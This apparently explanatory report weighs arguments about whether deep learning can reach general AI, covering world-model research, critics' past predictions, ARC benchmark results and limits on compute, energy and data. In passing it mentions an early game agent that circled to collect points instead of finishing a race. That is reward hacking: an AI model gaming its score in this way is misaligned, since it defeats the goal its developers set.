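A language model learns from a fixed record of text, so the theorem seems to rule out causal knowledge at any scale. But Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that text contains the results of other people's experiments. A table of altitudes and temperatures doesn't by itself show which affects the other, but an encyclopedia states that air gets colder higher up. A model can learn that sentence from patterns in words and then correctly answer a question about an intervention.

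Zečević and colleagues still deny that language models are causal. They think the models repeat causal claims, including false ones, without inferring them from physical evidence. Pearl dismissed large models as "castles in the air", but he later accepted the loophole. In an interview quoted in the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, he said the ladder's restrictions no longer hold "because the data is text", which may include information from the upper levels.

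Most people also know about altitude and temperature because someone told them, so learning a causal fact from text doesn't distinguish models from people. Causal questions that nobody has written about are harder. For those, the theorem applies to any person or model that only observes, and the remedy is to run an experiment or rely on an assumption from elsewhere. Models can do both. An agent that changes one line of code and reruns the tests is intervening, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the second level. The theorem is therefore a weak objection, and it applies only to the narrow reading of "current methods", in which a model only ever predicts text.

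### Must a general agent have a world model?

Another version of the objection is that networks trained to predict words or choose actions never form a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use this term for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

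Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned such a model, whatever its design. Their proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a drawer opens with an unknown probability p each time a robot pulls it. The robot gets a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

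- raise the left arm first, then have the drawer open at most k times in 100 pulls, or
- raise the right arm first, then have it open more than k times.

The robot's first movement shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If p is 0.7, a competent robot raises its right arm when k is 50 and its left when k is 90. It switches near k = 70, so an observer who tries every k can work out p without looking inside the robot. The same method works for every action in every situation, and together those probabilities make up a world model.

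For agents that sometimes fail, the error in each probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. Its chance of success on any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points for 101 sub-goals and 0.7 points for 10,001. Agents that plan further ahead must have more accurate models, but they can remain ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

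The proof assumes a finite world with fixed rules and an agent that sees everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions about the agent in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps making good decisions after many changes to its environment. Their result covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a diagnosis.

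These theorems don't settle the scaling debate. They show that developers don't need to build in a world model by hand, because training that produced a general agent would also have produced the model. But they don't show that any training method will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues infer that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Landgrebe and Smith, who think nobody can model the world adequately, could accept that inference and conclude that AGI is impossible. The theorem, however, requires only an approximate model, accurate enough for the agent's goals.

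### Othello and New York

Experimenters have looked for world models inside networks that learned only from sequences. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an eight-by-eight board. The model received only lists of moves, such as "C5" and "D6", and never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The model had not just memorised games, because when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on all openings was still only 0.02%.

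They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the model had random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its internal activity so that the probe read one disc as black instead of white. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

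Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by color. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence for an internal board from seven model families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

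#### An impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. A better test is to take two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The shortest-route model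 did so only about 10% of the time. A larger model, trained on 91 million random walks through the streets, did so about 50% of the time.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from correct directions with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the model's flawed map. The problem also affected navigation when the researchers added detours. When random detours replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced 75% of its turns.

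Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these models and found that the random-walk model does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited that activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

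The model makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long, unfamiliar journeys, the pattern for the current corner weakens, and the pattern for another corner can take over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other corner. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The impossible map therefore showed the model's navigation errors and was a poor guide to what it had learned about the streets.

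That defence doesn't apply to the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read its position reliably at only 12.7% of intersections, so its map was poor even though its directions were near-perfect. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed their tests but one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what is possible, and a model can imitate them without learning the rest.

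This matters for language models because most human text also records sensible actions, and contains little about what would have happened if people had acted differently. Training on a model's own attempts, including failed ones, may help provide some of that missing information. But the championship model also had far fewer games to learn from, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

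### Beyond the training data

Sublime argues that networks generalise too poorly out of distribution to become AGI. Generalising out of distribution means performing well in kinds of situations that were rare or absent in training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat strong players. But at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it had trained on, while even a weak human player can cope with a new map.

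Sublime also makes a general argument that repeated rounds of training bring smaller and smaller gains, because L, a measure of how far a trained system's competence extends beyond its examples, tends to zero as the examples increase. But L would also tend to zero if training succeeded completely, since examples that covered every kind of problem would leave nothing to extend to. The fall in L therefore does not show how much the system will be able to do by then.

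A further argument of Sublime's is that gradient descent needs a differentiable objective, meaning one with a usable slope, and that many real tasks have none. Reinforcement learning avoids this requirement. If the model produces attempt a with probability p(a), and the attempt earns reward R(a), the expected reward and its gradient are

J = Σ p(a) R(a) and ∇J = Σ R(a) ∇p(a)

Computing the gradient requires the slope of only the model's own probabilities, so R can be any score, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. But a task still needs a score, and a good one may be hard to find for open-ended work.

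Tests of generalisation have given mixed results. The Othello model handled an opening that was absent from its training data. The Manhattan random-walk model was trained on journeys that typically began nine moves from the destination, yet it reached 81% of destinations when the typical distance was 32 moves. It also took at least one illegal turn on 8.5% of those longer journeys, mostly in situations that almost never occurred in its training data. Networks can evidently generalise beyond their training data, but nobody can yet predict how far a given network will generalise. That uncertainty is a problem for an employer even when the average result is good.

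### Forming new concepts

People have invented concepts, such as number and entropy, that let them describe things they could not describe before. Cao doubts that a language model can do this alone. He compares the model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has "some small holes in it". In his view, the human mind keeps revising a graph of connected concepts, and a model with fixed weights cannot do this.

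A model with fixed weights can still form new concepts by defining them in words it already knows, as mathematicians define prime numbers using only whole numbers and division. It can then reason with those concepts, but it can't keep them for later use without notes or further training, so part of Cao's objection is about continual learning.

Networks have also produced things that were not in the human record. Sublime, though a critic, credits AlphaGo Zero with moves that people would never have considered, and AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Neither case settles whether networks can form new concepts, because Go has fixed rules and a new proof may use only existing concepts. Hassabis's Einstein Test, on general relativity, tests this ability more directly.

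Cao's own evidence has a similar weakness. His company, Unreasonable Labs, reports that when its system was asked for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, it proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so it isn't clear that either system invented anything.

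### What the critics are building

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, which is both impossible and useless. JEPA instead uses one network, E, to compress what the system sees into a shorter summary, and another, P, to predict the next summary. If x is the present view, a an action and y the view that follows, training reduces

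‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. E could cheat by giving every view the same summary, so designers have to add some way of preventing that. A system trained like this can try out actions in its predictor before it moves. A robot using V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta developed, moved objects on command that it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to extend the approach to longer and more abstract plans, but so far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

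Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes as its model AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by trial and error and beat the leading chess program, Stockfish. Most real-life tasks lack the exact score and unlimited free practice that chess provides. A badly chosen score can also teach the wrong behaviour. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

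LeCun's, Silver's and Cao's programmes all use gradient-trained networks. JEPA and AlphaZero are both deep networks, so success for LeCun or Silver would still be a success for deep learning on the wide reading. Cao's neurosymbolic approach departs further by adding explicit symbols and rules that the system can change after training, but it keeps a language model. Similar mixtures already existed in 2016, when the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol combined neural networks with a hand-designed search through possible moves.

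Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, agrees that something is missing but has been less specific about what. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that the models are so large, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Hassabis sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to look for new architectures.

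## How have earlier predictions about the limits of deep learning fared?

Critics were listing abilities that deep learning lacked long before 2026, and some of their claims are now old enough to check. A claim that no network can answer a certain kind of question is disproved as soon as one does, but the claim that deep learning alone will not produce AGI can be disproved only if somebody builds AGI that way. Critics have often cited specific limits as evidence for the broader claim, so the two have to be judged separately.

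### Ten limits from 2018

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. He wrote that it needed too much data, carried little over from one task to another, had no natural way to represent nested structures such as clauses within a sentence, and struggled with inferences that went beyond what a text stated. He also wrote that it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, could not distinguish causation from correlation, and assumed a stable world. The last two limits he listed were that its answers could not be fully trusted and that engineers found it hard to build on.

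He qualified nine of the ten with the words "thus far", so they mostly describe the networks of the time. He predicted that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI. He thought people were using a good method for sorting inputs into categories on problems of a different kind, not that "the underlying mathematics of deep learning are somehow flawed".

Several of Marcus's examples are precise enough to test. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 knows at once whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition, but language models now routinely use words newly defined in the prompt. He also knew of nobody who had tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, though chatbots now answer such questions every day.

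Another example has lasted better. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy a number from input to output in binary, using only even numbers. They copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. The reason is simple. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, and for a weight w that carries an input x forward, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = xδ

where δ is the error signal that reaches the weight from the layers above. If x is always 0, so is the gradient, and the weight never changes. The network learns only that the last output digit should be 0, so 1111 (15) comes out as 1110 (14).

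Today's models copy odd numbers easily, but their training data includes plenty of them. Developers have mostly dealt with the problem by making the training data much broader, and Marcus's remark that there was no general solution still holds. Opacity, unreliable answers and the need for huge amounts of training data also remain recognisable problems in 2026.

### The wall of 2022

Marcus made his best-known prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 were starting to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that the field was perhaps already approaching diminishing returns. He based this partly on DeepMind's paper on Gopher. Less than a month after the article appeared, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had clearly outperformed Gopher. Marcus also wrote that deep learning still struggled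 with arithmetic, but by 2025 GPT-5 could keep long running totals.

Marcus's most interesting evidence was a contest at the end of 2021, in which a program built entirely from hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one at NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The game creates a new dungeon each time, so a player cannot succeed by memorising the map. Marcus suspected that the networks lost because they were good at filling in between familiar examples and bad at anything new. If that was a lasting limit, networks should have kept failing at unfamiliar games.

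Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a fair account of its main thesis, which nobody has refuted. But he also suggested in the essay that progress might already be slowing in 2022, and that was wrong.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

The ARC tests come closest to checking the point about novelty. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out the rule behind a puzzle of coloured grids from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means finishing every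 level in no more actions than the human baseline.

Models can take ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the developer's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% (o3) | | |
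| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | | |
| March 2026 | | 0.51% (best model) | |
| July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The first score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and most of the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 81.2%, in the standard set-up.

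The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an AGI era on the basis of the adapted score. The criticism is fair for comparisons between companies, because the standard set-up treats all models alike. But the adapted set-up is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

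The test's designers also made a prediction that failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that they had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could finish. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This measure excludes computing costs. That run cost about $17,000 for the whole set of games, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted.

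Developers can also raise scores by working towards a particular test, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* interprets the earlier gains this way. One system, Poetiq, had a model write a program for each puzzle, then ran the program and corrected its errors. An observer objected that the method might not help with anything else. Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still tune a system to the format. In the 2026 competition, where entries ran offline on limited hardware, the winning score on secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose to 91.25% from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard and attributes such results to many separate design and training choices.

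Even so, the scores show that networks can now learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, which refutes the strong form of the 2022 claim.

### Two essays from the 2022 contest

An entrant to the Future Fund's contest put the chance of AGI by 2050 below 1%, largely because networks had no working memory, which the entrant defined as the ability to recall observations from beyond a single backpropagation step. In training, the error signal travels back only through the stretch of text or play that the network is processing. Earlier material may have changed the weights, but the network can't look it up. The entrant doubted that a network could learn to operate a separate memory well, but said that an agent that recalled such observations would refute the claim.

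By 2026 such agents were common. The ones Frieder describes record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which they read after the original observations have dropped out of the model's context. Their weights don't change during a game. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show how much memory matters. In the standard set-up, ARC Prize found that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* likewise reports that an earlier model had struggled to learn during a game partly because the test software discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the record.

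The essay treated the lack of working memory as a near-fatal obstacle, but developers got around it without a new theory of memory. The entrant could correctly reply that this memory belongs to the surrounding software, not the network. The narrower objection that these agents do not store lasting new skills in their weights still holds. The essay also suggested that transformers might soon prove no better than much simpler networks, but four years later most leading models still use them.

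The forecast itself cannot be proven wrong before 2050. When its main premise turns out to be false, the 1% estimate loses its support, but that doesn't show what the estimate should be.

#### No suitable kind of symbol

A second entrant, Veres, put the chance of AGI by 2043 close to zero. His argument concerned classical symbol systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols regardless of what they stand for. Such a system can infer A from "A and B", even if A is "the moon is made of green cheese". GPT-3 got that inference wrong, apparently because its answer depended on whether the moon really is made of cheese.

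Veres reasoned from the fact that language models write good computer code:

1. Python is a classical symbol system, because a published grammar defines every legal statement.
2. Language models write Python by imitating statistical patterns in examples, without having the grammar.
3. So a model's fluency in a language doesn't show that it has the rules behind the language.
4. People use such rules for planning and creative work, and networks struggle there.

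He gave the example of an operator that a 2018 proposal added to Python. A programmer can read one line of the grammar and use the operator correctly, but a network trained only on older code has no examples to imitate.

Veres concluded that deep learning would not reach AGI alone, with symbols it had learned for itself, or with a classical symbolic system attached. His argument does little to support the third conclusion, and he also wrote that combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning could produce very powerful systems.

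Later models weaken the fourth step. A model can now read a new rule in its prompt, as the programmer does. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes. In a separate test, ARC Prize let the model run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against the game. That is planning with explicit symbols, at least in a small and orderly world. The third step still stands, since fluent output doesn't show how a network produced it.

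#### Did the hybrids win?

Marcus has argued since well before 2018 for hybrids that join neural networks to symbolic programs. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds symbolic models of the games it plays.

Some evidence supports him. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without any neural network that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural program that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues had models play games by writing each game's rules as a program, testing the program against the game and planning with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with this software and 13.33% without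 it, using the same weights.

Critics and advocates of deep learning had disagreed about where the symbols would come from. Marcus wanted designers to build symbolic machinery into the system. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun replied that a network could learn to manipulate symbols from examples. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand was text that the model had written, which fits their view better. An agent that writes and runs Python fits both views, because people designed the language and a network learned to use it. If every such agent counts as a hybrid, Marcus was right that symbols would be useful, but his prediction is no longer a reason to doubt the 2026 recipe.

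### New mathematics

Some critics held that language models could only repeat or rearrange their training text. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", a well-known phrase that the Nautilus essay quotes. Open problems in mathematics test this claim well because the training text contains no solutions and a computer can check any proof a model produces.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a flow's speed become infinite. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November Anthropic and OpenAI produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, also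 appeared that month. Faisal credits it to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

So AI systems can produce important new results, but it is less clear how far they can produce new ideas. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports mathematicians' view that they were not learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution. The origin of its method is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea was partly human, though turning it into a complete proof still took far more than recall. It is similarly unclear how many of the ideas in the Riemann proof came from the model, because a mathematician worked on it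 with the model.

The ARC Prize organisers seem to think invention is the next gap to measure. They plan a fourth test for early 2027, with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Paid work

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, made a more careful prediction. He noticed that companies were demonstrating their new reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can generate large amounts of checked training data. He expected the method to work much less well on open-ended problems. The 2026 proofs are consistent with this, since they come from mathematics, the field where checking is easiest.

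The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether progress extends beyond mathematics and code. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, a sixteenfold rise in about a year on work that no program can mark. Progress has therefore reached well beyond mathematics and code, although the model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

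### Predictions by scaling's advocates

Advocates of deep learning have made bad predictions too, usually about timing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. By March 2022, according to the Nautilus essay, it had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2015 Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang described fully self-driving cars as essentially a solved problem. Waymo's cars now drive themselves on public roads, but this took years longer than Musk and Huang had suggested. Musk also expected AI to be smarter than any individual person by about the end of 2025. At that time, the best agent could complete one in forty freelance projects.

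The boldest claim about scaling came from Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" If he meant that developers needed no new methods, reports from late 2024 are evidence against his claim. That November, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from enlarging the text-prediction stage of training had levelled off. Sutskever had been one of the most influential believers in scaling, but his new company had much less money than its rivals, which gave him a reason to play down the value of size. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities".

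These reports show that the largest developers had stopped getting the improvements they wanted from size alone, as Marcus quickly pointed out. They don't show that the scaling laws had broken down, because under a power law each further improvement requires more compute than the last. OpenAI employees and other researchers also blamed a shortage of good text, and synthetic data that made the new model resemble older ones.

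By then developers had started to scale how long models reason before they answer, and OpenAI had released one such model, o1. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Marcus accepted that longer reasoning would help for a while on some kinds of problems, but thought it was "probably not enough" to rescue the approach. Within two years of his article, ARC-AGI-2 scores had risen from 3% to 95.8%.

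Whether the record favours the critics or the advocates of scaling depends on what each side meant by the term. If scaling meant only building a larger text predictor, the critics were right that developers would need something else. If it also included adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning, the advocates have the better record, because those additions removed several alleged limits within two years. This does not vindicate advocates who thought the methods of 2022 were already sufficient, or critics who expected the missing ingredient to be built-in symbols or a theory of memory. If scaling meant any training by gradient descent, nothing fundamental changed, since developers still trained all these models that way.

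### A passed test and general intelligence

Critics have often pointed to a task that networks could not do and inferred that networks lacked some general ability. When a later model did the task, some advocates inferred that it had the ability. Neither inference is reliable, because a model can excel at a task for reasons that don't carry over to other tasks.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case, scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted set-up but about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, by Anthropic's figures. A likely reason, given by ARC Prize, is that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Marcus expected many problems with open-ended tasks for the same reason. On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in the bet he made with the policy researcher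 Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

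## How far can compute, data and efficiency grow in twenty years?

Raising models' scores over the past few years took rapidly growing amounts of money, chips and electricity, which cannot keep growing that fast indefinitely. Developers also need data and algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that reach the same result with less compute. Some of these five inputs will reach their limits much sooner than others.

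### Money

Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI, puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. That is about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If one company's spending grew fourfold each year from $40 billion, it would pass 1% of world output in early 2029 and all of it in 2032. Threefold growth would delay the second date only until about 2034. Ordinary economic growth hardly helps, because at 3% a year the economy would be only 1.8 times larger after twenty years. Growth in spending therefore has to slow sharply within a few years, unless AI itself makes the economy many times larger, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

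Developers could also take a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Taking the rest would at least double their supply, but they could do that only once.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Physical shortages already limit this growth. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply, so developers will not build all of them.

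The agency still expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, or growth of 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. That share is equivalent to 44 gigawatts running day and night. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 44 gigawatts would cost about $1.7 trillion.

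Computing capacity could not keep growing 2.6 times a year until 2046. Twenty years at that rate would multiply it by 2.6²⁰, or about 200 million. If AI uses 100 terawatt-hours a year now and chips become 1,000 times more energy-efficient, AI would need 20 million terawatt-hours a year by 2046, more than 600 times the electricity the world uses today.

### Are chips still improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (December 2025) that hardware gains are nearly exhausted. He notes that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with moving data across the chip. Most of a modern chip's area therefore holds memory, and extra arithmetic units would sit idle waiting for data.

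According to Dettmers, GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and later gains came from features that can each be added only once, such as storing numbers with fewer bits. Each halving, from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, can roughly double a chip's speed, but only two more halvings are possible. Dettmers expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. He argues that steady progress requires exponentially growing computation, and that cheaper chips used to offset the cost. Because they no longer do, he expected scaling to last only one or two more years. His definition of AGI is also more demanding than the one used here, because it includes physical work.

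Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers use their hardware inefficiently. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that large training runs often achieve only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do, and that models answering users often achieve less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so the effect of the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 GPUs each, had yet to appear.

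Fu's reply shows that there is limited room for improvement. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, equal to about 20 months of growth at 2.6 times a year. No real system reaches 100%, partly because of the delays in moving data that Dettmers describes.

Later results count against Dettmers's timing. Epoch AI has a second measure of hardware capacity, which estimates how much work agents can do and includes memory and communication between chips. It grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the parts Dettmers considers the bottleneck were improving faster than arithmetic. But both figures include growth from buying more chips, so neither shows that a dollar buys more capacity.

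*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, so progress in text prediction had not levelled off by late 2026. The faster fall could come from larger models, better data or better methods, so it does not refute his claim about chips.

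### Data

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow as the square root of compute. If compute grows 2.6 times a year, it will increase by a factor of 46 in four years, and the data requirement by a factor of 6.8. A model that started with K2-Horizon's 17 trillion tokens would then need 115 trillion, and after twenty years at the same rate it would need 240,000 trillion. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

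Developers have begun to make up the shortage with synthetic text, which supplied roughly 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's tokens. In January 2026 Dettmers described an inexpensive way to generate training material for coding agents. His team gave a model a correct program, picked a function at random and told the model to fix a bug there, although none existed. The model usually found something worth improving. It then wrote a bug report based on its change and, in a second attempt, tried to fix the original program from that report. The team used the overlap between the two changes as a rough check on quality.

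After a few GPU-days of training on synthetic data about a private collection of code, a model with 32 billion parameters could match or beat the model that had generated the data, at least on that code. Synthetic data can therefore make a model more capable than the one that generated it, but this result concerns a narrow subject, with real programs to learn from. Synthetic text can also limit a model's performance, as it may have done with OpenAI's Orion.

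Training a model on problems with checkable answers doesn't require human text, because a computer can generate new problems indefinitely. But a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens to write. The method therefore eases the shortage of data by using more compute, and it works only for problems whose answers can be checked.

Video is far more plentiful than text. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of it, and by 2020 users were uploading about 260 million hours a year to YouTube alone. Much of this is repetitive, and nobody knows how much a model's abstract reasoning would improve from training on it. Video also rarely records the forces and movements that a robot has to produce. Dettmers considers data on physical action too expensive to collect at the scale robots would need.

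### How efficiency multiplies compute

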